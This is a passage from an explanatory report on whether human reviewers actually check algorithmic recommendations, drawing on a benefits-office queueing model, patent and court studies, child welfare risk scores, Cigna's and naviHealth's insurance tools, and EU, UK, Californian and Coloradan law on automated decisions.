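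Real warning signs are less reliable. Suppose 180 of the 900 claims look doubtful and contain half of the tool's errors. If caseworkers check those first and use the remaining time to check other claims at random, about 32 errors go uncaught. If the doubtful-looking claims contain only a tenth of the errors, about 49 go uncaught, which is worse than checking at random. At 2,160 claims a day, a caseworker may notice a warning sign but has no time to act on it.

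Selection therefore works better when the tool's errors look unusual. Bartolucci and Vivo list missing calculations, vague citations and inconsistencies with the source material as signs of a risky draft. A reviewer can spot a missing calculation at a glance, but has to read the source to find an inconsistency with it. When the tool misreads a redundancy payment as a wage, the screen shows an ordinary income figure and the claim looks routine.

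### Evidence from reviewers without AI

Studies of patent examiners and appeal judges offer evidence on how busy professionals review other people's work. The studies examined real decisions over several years, but did not involve AI.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, analysed more than a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10% to 15%, so they could compare the same examiner's decisions with more and less time, while controlling for years of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so the results are unlikely to reflect easier cases going to senior staff.

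Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also issued fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents. When their time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Inventors of the additional patents were less likely to obtain protection in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. This suggests some of the additional grants were mistakes, although it does not identify which ones.

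An appeal court is closer to the benefits office, because its judges review a decision that somebody else has made. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied civil appeals in two US appeal courts whose caseloads jumped by more than 40% after a surge of immigration cases that began in 2002. The civil cases were unrelated to the surge, yet both courts began to overturn lower courts' civil rulings less often, while the rate in the neighbouring Third Circuit stayed roughly level. One of the two had also overturned fewer rulings a few years earlier, when five of its 13 judgeships were vacant, and the number recovered after new judges arrived.

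Given that recovery, a lasting change in the law or in the kinds of appeal is an unlikely explanation. Huang's data cannot show whether the rulings left standing were wrong, or how the extra work affected the judges and their staff. But they support the queueing model's central prediction that a reviewer's willingness to disturb an existing decision can depend on how many unrelated cases are waiting.

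### Why overriding costs more than accepting

Some organisations also make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends which immigration cases staff should act on next. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which is based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests.

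Privacy International suggests that officials facing targets and backlogs may approve recommendations because it is less work. The group inferred this from the tool's design and had no data on how carefully officials checked. According to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office said it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. Staff must also enter an accepted action in a separate casework system before it can happen, which gives them another chance to stop it.

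In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of people affected by the tool said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. Neither a signature nor a record without reasons shows whether the official read the file.

Patent examiners face a similar imbalance. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot set out grounds for rejection must grant the patent. As Frakes and Wasserman explain, a grant requires essentially no justification, while even a weak rejection takes longer to write. A rejection may also bring a reply that the examiner has to deal with. This helps explain why examiners with less time granted more patents instead of making more mistakes in both directions.

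Requiring reasons for an override can be sensible, because it discourages arbitrary decisions and shows the organisation where its tool fails. It would also take the benefits office little time. At 900 claims a day, spending five minutes explaining each of the nine or so overrides would take about 45 minutes, or 1% of the office's working time. The greater danger is that caseworkers who find a probable error will let it stand to avoid the paperwork. If they did this with a third of the errors they found, surviving errors would rise from about 45 to 48 at 900 claims, but from about 8 to 13 at 360. Paperwork required only for overrides would do proportionally more damage at the lower caseload because staff there still have time to find most of the errors.

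Fear of blame may also discourage overrides, because a caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the tool, while one who wrongly overrides the tool has to defend the decision alone. At least one company reportedly made the penalty explicit. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays, used an algorithm to predict how many days patients would need in a nursing home. Ars Technica, citing documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT, reported that the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the prediction. It narrowed the target to 1% in 2023, and staff who missed it faced discipline or dismissal.

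One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. STAT's summary of its reporting, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target, which would allow more exceptions than a limit on every stay. A case manager who let one patient stay longer might still need to offset those days with shorter stays for others. naviHealth told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. But if the reported target and penalties are accurate, staff had a strong personal reason to treat the estimates as limits.

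### Faster targets and smaller teams

When a tool speeds up work, managers can leave the saved time for checking or ask staff to handle more cases. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes software tested at the insurer UnitedHealthcare that helps doctors and nurses review requests for care. In testing, it cut the average review by six to ten minutes, although the reviewer still had to verify the main evidence. The report warns that reviewers may face pressure to rubber-stamp such tools' recommendations. The time saving does not show that this happened, or that the company raised anyone's caseload target.

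Resetting a target after a surge could make the surge's lower level of checking permanent. When the benefits office receives 900 claims a day during a surge, its caseworkers spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each. Suppose managers treat this as the normal pace and, when the volume falls back to 360 claims a day, keep only the five caseworkers needed to maintain it. Those five have time to fully check 83 claims a day, or 23%. About 18 of the tool's 22 errors would then go uncaught, compared with 8 when the office had 12 caseworkers for the same number of claims.

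A short average review time can also hide later work. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the review takes half an hour, but reviewers miss errors in 15% of outputs, and each of those outputs needs an average of about two hours and 20 minutes of further work. The overall average is 51 minutes, so AI still saves time. But managers who measured only the first review would see 30 minutes and might cut far too many staff.

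Waiting times may not improve either, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. If manual work would keep the team busy half the time, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The AI shortens waits only if manual work would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

Insurance may be a real example of staffing cuts. TechSpot reported that US employment of claims adjusters, who assess insurance claims, fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026 as insurers expanded their use of AI. A former adjuster at a large insurer said that its AI system often misclassified claims and produced faulty summaries, which gave staff more work. It is unclear from the employment figures whether AI caused the fall or whether the remaining adjusters had more claims each. Some insurers now settle many claims without an adjuster, and Lemonade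 said that automation handled about 55% of its claims.

### What staff never get to read

Rankings can affect outcomes even if staff carefully check every case they open. The Home Office's IPIC tool lists its recommendations in priority order. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take forward, not whether to grant or refuse an application. If staff eventually reach every case, the order mainly affects how long people wait. If new cases arrive faster than staff can deal with them, a low-ranked case may never be opened, which leaves no decision for anyone to override. A low rank could be an advantage for someone facing enforcement action. It is not known whether IPIC's rankings have left any cases unopened.

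A ranking can also determine which recommendations get checked. Suppose the benefits office's tool attaches a confidence score to each recommendation, and caseworkers use their 194 full checks on the claims with the lowest scores. This works well if wrong recommendations usually get lower scores. But if the claim with the misread redundancy payment gets a high score, it will be among the last in line for a check, and the tool will have determined both the recommendation and whether anyone examines it.

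An AI summary selects what the adjuster sees within a single file. Insurers use AI to condense medical records that can run to hundreds of pages, and TechSpot reported a former adjuster's warning that an omitted detail could lead to an inaccurate payout. An adjuster with time to read the full record can find that detail, but one who has time only for the summary may think hard about the claim and still get it wrong, because the summary gives no sign of the omission.

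## What has been found in agencies, insurers and employers that use these systems?

Staff do not always defer to an advisory system. Child welfare workers in two American counties often disagreed with the risk scores they were shown, and in one county they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. At two large health insurers, however, leaked documents, interviews and court filings suggest that a computer's output decided many cases, although both companies deny this.

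### Child welfare workers who kept their own view

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose some teams to receive a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being removed from home within two years. At the time of the study, a child with a score below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports.

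The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, though some took one minute and others 40. They read about the family's past contact with the authorities, then read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to look at the score only after this discussion. The transcripts come close to a direct test of whether the score became the de facto decision, because they record what the team thought before seeing it and what the team did afterwards.

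Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision, both times towards investigating. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's injuries more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 made a team uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, so it alerted colleagues who were already handling another report about the same child.

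Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, since they had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When an extreme score contradicted their view, they usually looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol problems, and that it lacked information about the circumstances. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the boy appeared to have food and soap and had got home from school.

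Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not use the new report and so could not account for a recent injury or a parent's relapse. Others rested on guesswork. Caseworkers tended to assume that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool had no data on criminal records. They also never questioned a score that matched their own view, so the tool could have made them more confident when both were wrong. The study is evidence that staff kept their own view, but it did not establish whether their judgement was better than the tool's.

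Across the reports with scores, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. But the estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. It is also hard to calculate a rate from the two changed decisions, because only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score.

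The teams knew researchers were recording them, and the county had only recently introduced the tool. They had learned in training that the score did not require any particular action. Staff who have used a tool for years, or whose managers expect them to follow it, might behave differently. There was a hint of this in one meeting, where caseworkers worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a report.

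Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate a report. Some time after introducing the scoring tool in 2016, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases. The fault provided a rarer kind of evidence, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study how staff respond to bad advice in real work.

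One study found that screeners changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, but were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed from other information in the case that the score did not fit. Many of the errors were small, which made them harder to notice but also less harmful if missed. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that staff simply obey the tool. The errors were also accidental, whereas most experiments plant them deliberately.

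Experience may be part of the explanation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. The senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even for cases with the same score. The closer match does not prove that newer staff were copying the score, but it is a concern because staff turnover in this field is high, and an agency could lose the people most used to deciding without the tool without any change in its procedures.

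A larger trial, in Northampton County, found that a risk score can have a substantial effect. Over 14 months, supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records for a randomly chosen subset of 4,752 child referrals. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and made little difference to lower-risk cases. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

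The two trials are less contradictory than they look. Staff in both counties paid most attention to the highest scores, and the two decisions that changed in Douglas County went in the same direction as the changes in Northampton County. Northampton supervisors had the score while they were reading the case, whereas the Douglas County teams saw it after they had formed a view. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles, people under time pressure relied more on advice they saw first, which would suggest a larger effect in Northampton. But the two counties were making different decisions, so the order may not explain the difference between their results. Baron and colleagues' result also suggests that an output that changes outcomes may be improving them.

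### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It compares each bill for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system flags the claim for denial. A company doctor, called a medical director, then signs the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

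In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file. One former doctor at the company said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

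At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. They would take 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each, the time a full check takes in the invented benefits office. A single medical director signed 121,000 denials in the two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the reported figures are right, the doctors were only signing denials already determined by the list.

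The former employees described a process in which there was no other evidence to look at, so automation bias is a poor description of it. The cause seems to be the cost of review rather than overload. According to ProPublica, a conventional denial, which a nurse and then a doctor examine, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had been paying many small claims without review because checking them cost more than the bill. The former executive who helped build PxDx said the list made it cheap to deny such claims, and that requiring doctors to review each one would mean hiring many more doctors.

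According to an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the list, and officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a conventional denial really cost a few hundred dollars, the change would save money only if nobody examined the claims individually. The caseload was enormous because the process was designed without a real check, whereas in the benefits office the caseload grows first and leaves no time for checks.

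The change also reversed the default for claims that nobody had time to examine. Cigna used to pay them, but under PxDx a claim that did not match the list was denied by default. For US patent examiners who run short of time, granting a patent is easier than rejecting the application. When staff lack time, the result therefore tends to be whichever outcome the organisation has made easiest.

Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, no patient loses care. A spokesperson called the report a "mischaracterization" (Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*), and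 the company later said it was "riddled with factual errors" (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

PxDx appears to be a fixed list of rules rather than a model that learned from data, but the test for a de facto decision applies equally to both kinds of system.

The number of wrong denials is much harder to establish. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, which had confirmed that he was deficient. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence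 of its accuracy. A congressional letter to the company, also reported by ProPublica, cited a rate of about 80% for overturned denials, but that figure was for requests for approval before treatment, not for PxDx.

The lawsuit has not settled the matter. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. Courthouse News reported that the judge also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a March 2027 deadline to finish arguing whether the case can cover a whole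 class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

The dispute over naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, is less clear-cut. The company told case managers to keep nursing-home stays close to the length predicted by its tool, nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with similar people in a database of six million. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans.

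*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives UnitedHealth Group's fullest description of who decides whether to cover care. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, work with patients and nursing homes and can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who is unsure whether the insurance covers a stay refers the case to one of about 122 physicians who serve as medical directors. According to the company, only these physicians issue denials on medical grounds, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

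Even on this account, coordinators use the prediction to help choose when to next review whether a stay should continue. Suppose two patients have the same injury, but the tool predicts a 15-day stay for one and a 30-day stay for the other. If the reviews follow the predictions, the first patient could lose coverage two weeks before anyone asks whether the second still needs it. This could happen without any physician looking at the prediction. UnitedHealth Group points out that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that federal rules require periodic assessments in any case.

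Individual cases suggest a more direct influence. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The tool predicted that she would leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

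That physician might have reached the same conclusion from the notes and added the estimate as support. The case also dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and involved a different insurer. But the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prediction was only for planning a patient's discharge.

A second patient, insured by UnitedHealthcare, had a broken leg. Her doctor had ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the tool predicted a stay of 15 days. The notice ending her coverage came a couple of days after the predicted date. She stayed for nearly three months and faced a bill of almost $40,000. Ross and Herman reported that she lost two appeals, the second decided by an outside organisation that found no medical need for daily skilled care, so at least some other reviewers would also have denied coverage. A judge later ruled that the insurer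 should pay in full. Reporters also select striking cases, so these two cannot show how often payment stopped at the predicted date.

Documents and former staff describe pressure to follow the tool, in addition to the targets of 3% and then 1%. Ars Technica reports that one case manager told STAT she lost her job for missing the target and falling behind on the paperwork for her daily caseload. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts that when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The time those physicians spent on each case has not been established.

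Over the same period, the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, which summarised the Senate subcommittee's report. The increase cannot be attributed to nH Predict, because the company was automating several parts of the process at once. The figures also cover refusals made before care began, whereas the dispute about predicted discharge dates mainly concerns stays already under way. UnitedHealthcare said that the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices.

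Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court may therefore have to determine whether the physicians who signed the denials actually made the decisions.

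In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. She ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered it to produce performance reviews, pay records and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the tool's predictions. So far, the evidence that they were comes from leaked documents and former employees' accounts.

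On 1 September 2026, the same magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a late defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs say they overpaid for insurance because a tool replaced the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to contest those damages under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had argued that the company raised this defence far too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

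LeadingAge reported that two senators wrote to the heads of UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers in July 2026, after federal inspectors found that barriers to care following hospital stays persisted and sometimes worsened.

### Why some staff resisted and others did not

Three of these workplaces contrast most sharply. The entries for Cigna and naviHealth rely partly on accounts from former employees and leaked documents, and the companies dispute the conclusions drawn from these sources.

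| | Douglas County | Cigna's PxDx | naviHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 12 minutes | 1.2 seconds | Not established |
| What the person deciding knew | Family history and the full report | The flagged claim, without the patient's file | The patient's clinical information |
| When the output arrived | After a first discussion | Before the doctor signed | Before the decision to end coverage |
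| Pressure on staff | Occasional worry about a supervisor | Monthly scorecards showing speed | Discipline or dismissal for missing a target |

Time per case is the most obvious difference. The Douglas County teams had about 600 times as long as Cigna's doctors, and several people shared the work. Reviewers need at least enough time to open a file to find a reason to disagree with the output. But the naviHealth staff who objected had already noticed that a patient needed longer care. More time per case would not have helped them much if the obstacle was what happened after they spoke up.

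Local knowledge seems to matter for a similar reason. Douglas County caseworkers could explain a surprising score because they knew, for example, that a child did not stay overnight with the parent whose record had probably raised it. Cigna's doctors had no such knowledge to help them question a flag. At naviHealth, the coordinators who dealt with patients directly had this knowledge, but physicians further away had the power to deny coverage. The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series describes employees who felt that technology was replacing their medical discretion when patients obviously still needed care.

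The coordinators could approve a longer stay by themselves, but a target enforced by dismissal would have made doing so risky. The Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides, yet they still overrode wrong scores. Asking for permission is a nuisance, but it lets the worker share responsibility for the decision. Under a numerical target, the worker gets no credit for being right about a particular patient.

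Staff also faced different consequences for their mistakes. A caseworker who wrongly closes a report may later learn that a child was hurt, which may be why both of the decisions that changed in Douglas County changed towards investigating. A Cigna doctor who wrongly denied a claim would seldom hear about it if 95% of patients did not appeal. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, K was large for the caseworker and close to zero for the insurer, even though the patient had to pay the bill.

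The cases are consistent with the idea that staff resist advice when they have time, knowledge, authority and no penalty for disagreeing, but they cannot show which of these four conditions matters most or whether all are needed. Douglas County had nearly all of them and Cigna's process had almost none, so any one of the four could account for the difference between the two.

The evidence also reached the public in different ways, so comparing the two groups may exaggerate how much child welfare agencies and insurers differ in general. Douglas County agreed to videotape its meetings for the study, which a county with a careless process might not have done. The accounts of Cigna and naviHealth came from leaks, unhappy former employees and lawsuits, which rarely start in places where the process works well. People may also find it easier to ignore a score of 12 out of 20, which does not specify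 an action, than a flag to deny a claim.

Natural variation in workload pressure within one workplace would be stronger evidence, such as when the same caseworkers handle the same kind of report in quiet and busy weeks. Frakes and Wasserman had that kind of evidence for patent examiners. None of the studies of child welfare scores made that comparison, so they do not show whether the Douglas County teams would have kept their own view with two minutes per report.

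Basic evidence is missing for some public uses of AI. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults, uses AI to summarise the referrals it receives. A summary could help a dangerous person stay in work if it leaves out an earlier complaint, or help end a career if it leaves out the person's explanation. It is not known whether either has happened. Finding out would require giving staff the same referrals with and without the summaries, including summaries that contain mistakes. The Home Office's asylum pilot did not test the effect of such mistakes because its specialists removed the faulty summaries first.

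## When does the law treat a recommendation as the decision?

Someone refused by a computer often has legal rights that someone refused by an official does not, such as the right to have a person look at the case again. Laws that grant these rights need a way to classify decisions in which an official signs what a computer recommended. The EU's highest court based its classification on how heavily the decision-maker relied on the computer's output. Under British and Californian law, the classification depends on what the reviewer did. Colorado has adopted rules that presume the output mattered if the decision-maker saw it. Each approach can miss cases in which the advice determined the outcome.

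### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but requires safeguards for all of them.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether this right covered a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's score, and a lender had then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender chose whom to lend to. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan.

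The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and the lender generally would not know. The agency would know, but would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision.

This legal test is the closest to the test for a de facto decision, since it depends on the effect of the output rather than on who signed. But the court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. A lender that refuses 99% of low-scoring applicants clearly draws strongly on the score, while one that refuses 70% after reading their bank statements might not. The ruling also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less clear how it applies to an organisation that runs its own tool.

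### What counts as meaningful involvement

EU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account. The UK has also changed its own version of the GDPR, replacing the old rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a significant decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

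*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the Article 22C safeguards as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. None of them applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the result.

The articles do not explain in detail what a reviewer has to do. The regulator, the ICO, published its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March as a draft for consultation. It said it would withdraw the previous version only once it had finalised the new one. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An organisation that bases its procedures on the draft will need to check them against the final wording.

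Older guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018 while the UK was still a member, is more concrete. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation cannot avoid the rules by having someone routinely apply the computer's output without any real influence on the result.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Drivers had challenged the company's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed those decisions. The court found that having a person in the process was not enough, because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic.

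Uber's €825 million fine in August 2026 is far better known but less informative about how much human review is enough. The finding concerned fully automated deactivations, so there was no human review to assess. Uber has appealed, but even if it loses, the case may add little on this question.

California has a more explicit definition in its privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, this means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if that person:

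- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who reads only the ranking fails the second condition, so the regulations would cover the tool. They would not cover it if the recruiter read each application properly and had the power to depart from the ranking. None of the three conditions is about how much time the reviewer had, but a reviewer would find it hard to analyse "any other relevant information" in two minutes.

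In 2026, California legislators also took up the question for employment in SB 947. As introduced, the bill proposed to stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the output of an automated system, and to require a person to check that output against other evidence. Human review would therefore be mandatory, whereas under the privacy regulations it is a way for a business to fall outside the rules.

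### Colorado's presumption

Colorado sets a lower threshold. SB 26-189, which replaced an AI act that never took effect, covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the output to be more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

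Outsiders can rarely prove that an output affected the outcome, so the state's attorney general created a presumption in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions.

The law presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output is a rank, score, classification, recommendation or similar about a person, and the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Nobody has to show that the recommendation caused the reviewer to agree with it. Once a recruiter has seen an applicant's score, the employer has to show that the score did not materially influence the decision.

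The employer can do this with evidence about the person who decided. Such evidence can show that the person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct that review; and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips on the consequence: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

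The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The score is presumed to have had a material influence because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's review. It would have no such evidence if the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without considering anything else.

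The reference to time, which is particularly relevant to a heavy caseload, was a late addition. In August the department had published two versions of the test for comment, and neither listed time among the evidence. Under the stricter version, an output fell outside the law only if its effect was trivial or incidental, and an organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. The looser version exempted an output if other information had played a significantly larger role. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, organisations would find the looser version easier to satisfy. The adopted rules list largely the same evidence as that version, with time added.

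A judgement recorded before someone sees the advice is close to direct evidence of what they would have decided without it. A record of independent review is weaker evidence. The specialists in Anthropic's experiment had the time, expertise and authority to reach their own view, yet they mostly chose the methods the agent favoured. An employer whose staff worked the same way could probably still rebut Colorado's presumption.

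### What follows if the presumption stands

If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, it must give the rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days that explains the tool's role. The candidate can then ask for more information, which the employer must supply within 15 days, and for a human review. The employer has 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete the review, and it may not use AI to assist with the review. The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

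The statute grants the right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the organisation to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision had severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing.

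The same draft gave an example of how narrow a review could be. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without examining any other evidence. That may be adequate for a fixed cut-off, but it would be a poor review of a recommendation that depended on how the tool interpreted a payment, because a tool can work as designed and still misread a document.

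These rights matter more under the new law than they would have under the old one. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, the new law dropped the old law's requirements that organisations assess the impact of their AI systems and have a risk management policy. Those requirements could have exposed a problem before anyone complained.

### Tools that only summarise

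Colorado's statutory definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The question of influence therefore does not arise for these tools, and the presumption does not apply to their output.

The word "solely" limits the exclusion. A tool like Nevada's appeals assistant would not qualify for the exclusion because it also recommends an outcome. A tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser would probably qualify if a Colorado organisation used it for a comparable decision.

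The exclusion makes sense for most office software, since few people would want a legal notice every time someone used a translation program. But it also covers summaries that change a decision by leaving something out. Suppose a landlord's assistant rejects an applicant after reading a two-line summary that mentions three late rent payments but omits the letter showing that the bank was at fault. The assistant would have accepted the applicant after reading the letter. The applicant has no right under this law to learn that the landlord used the summary, although the presumption would have covered a score that led to the same rejection.

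### Status and enforcement

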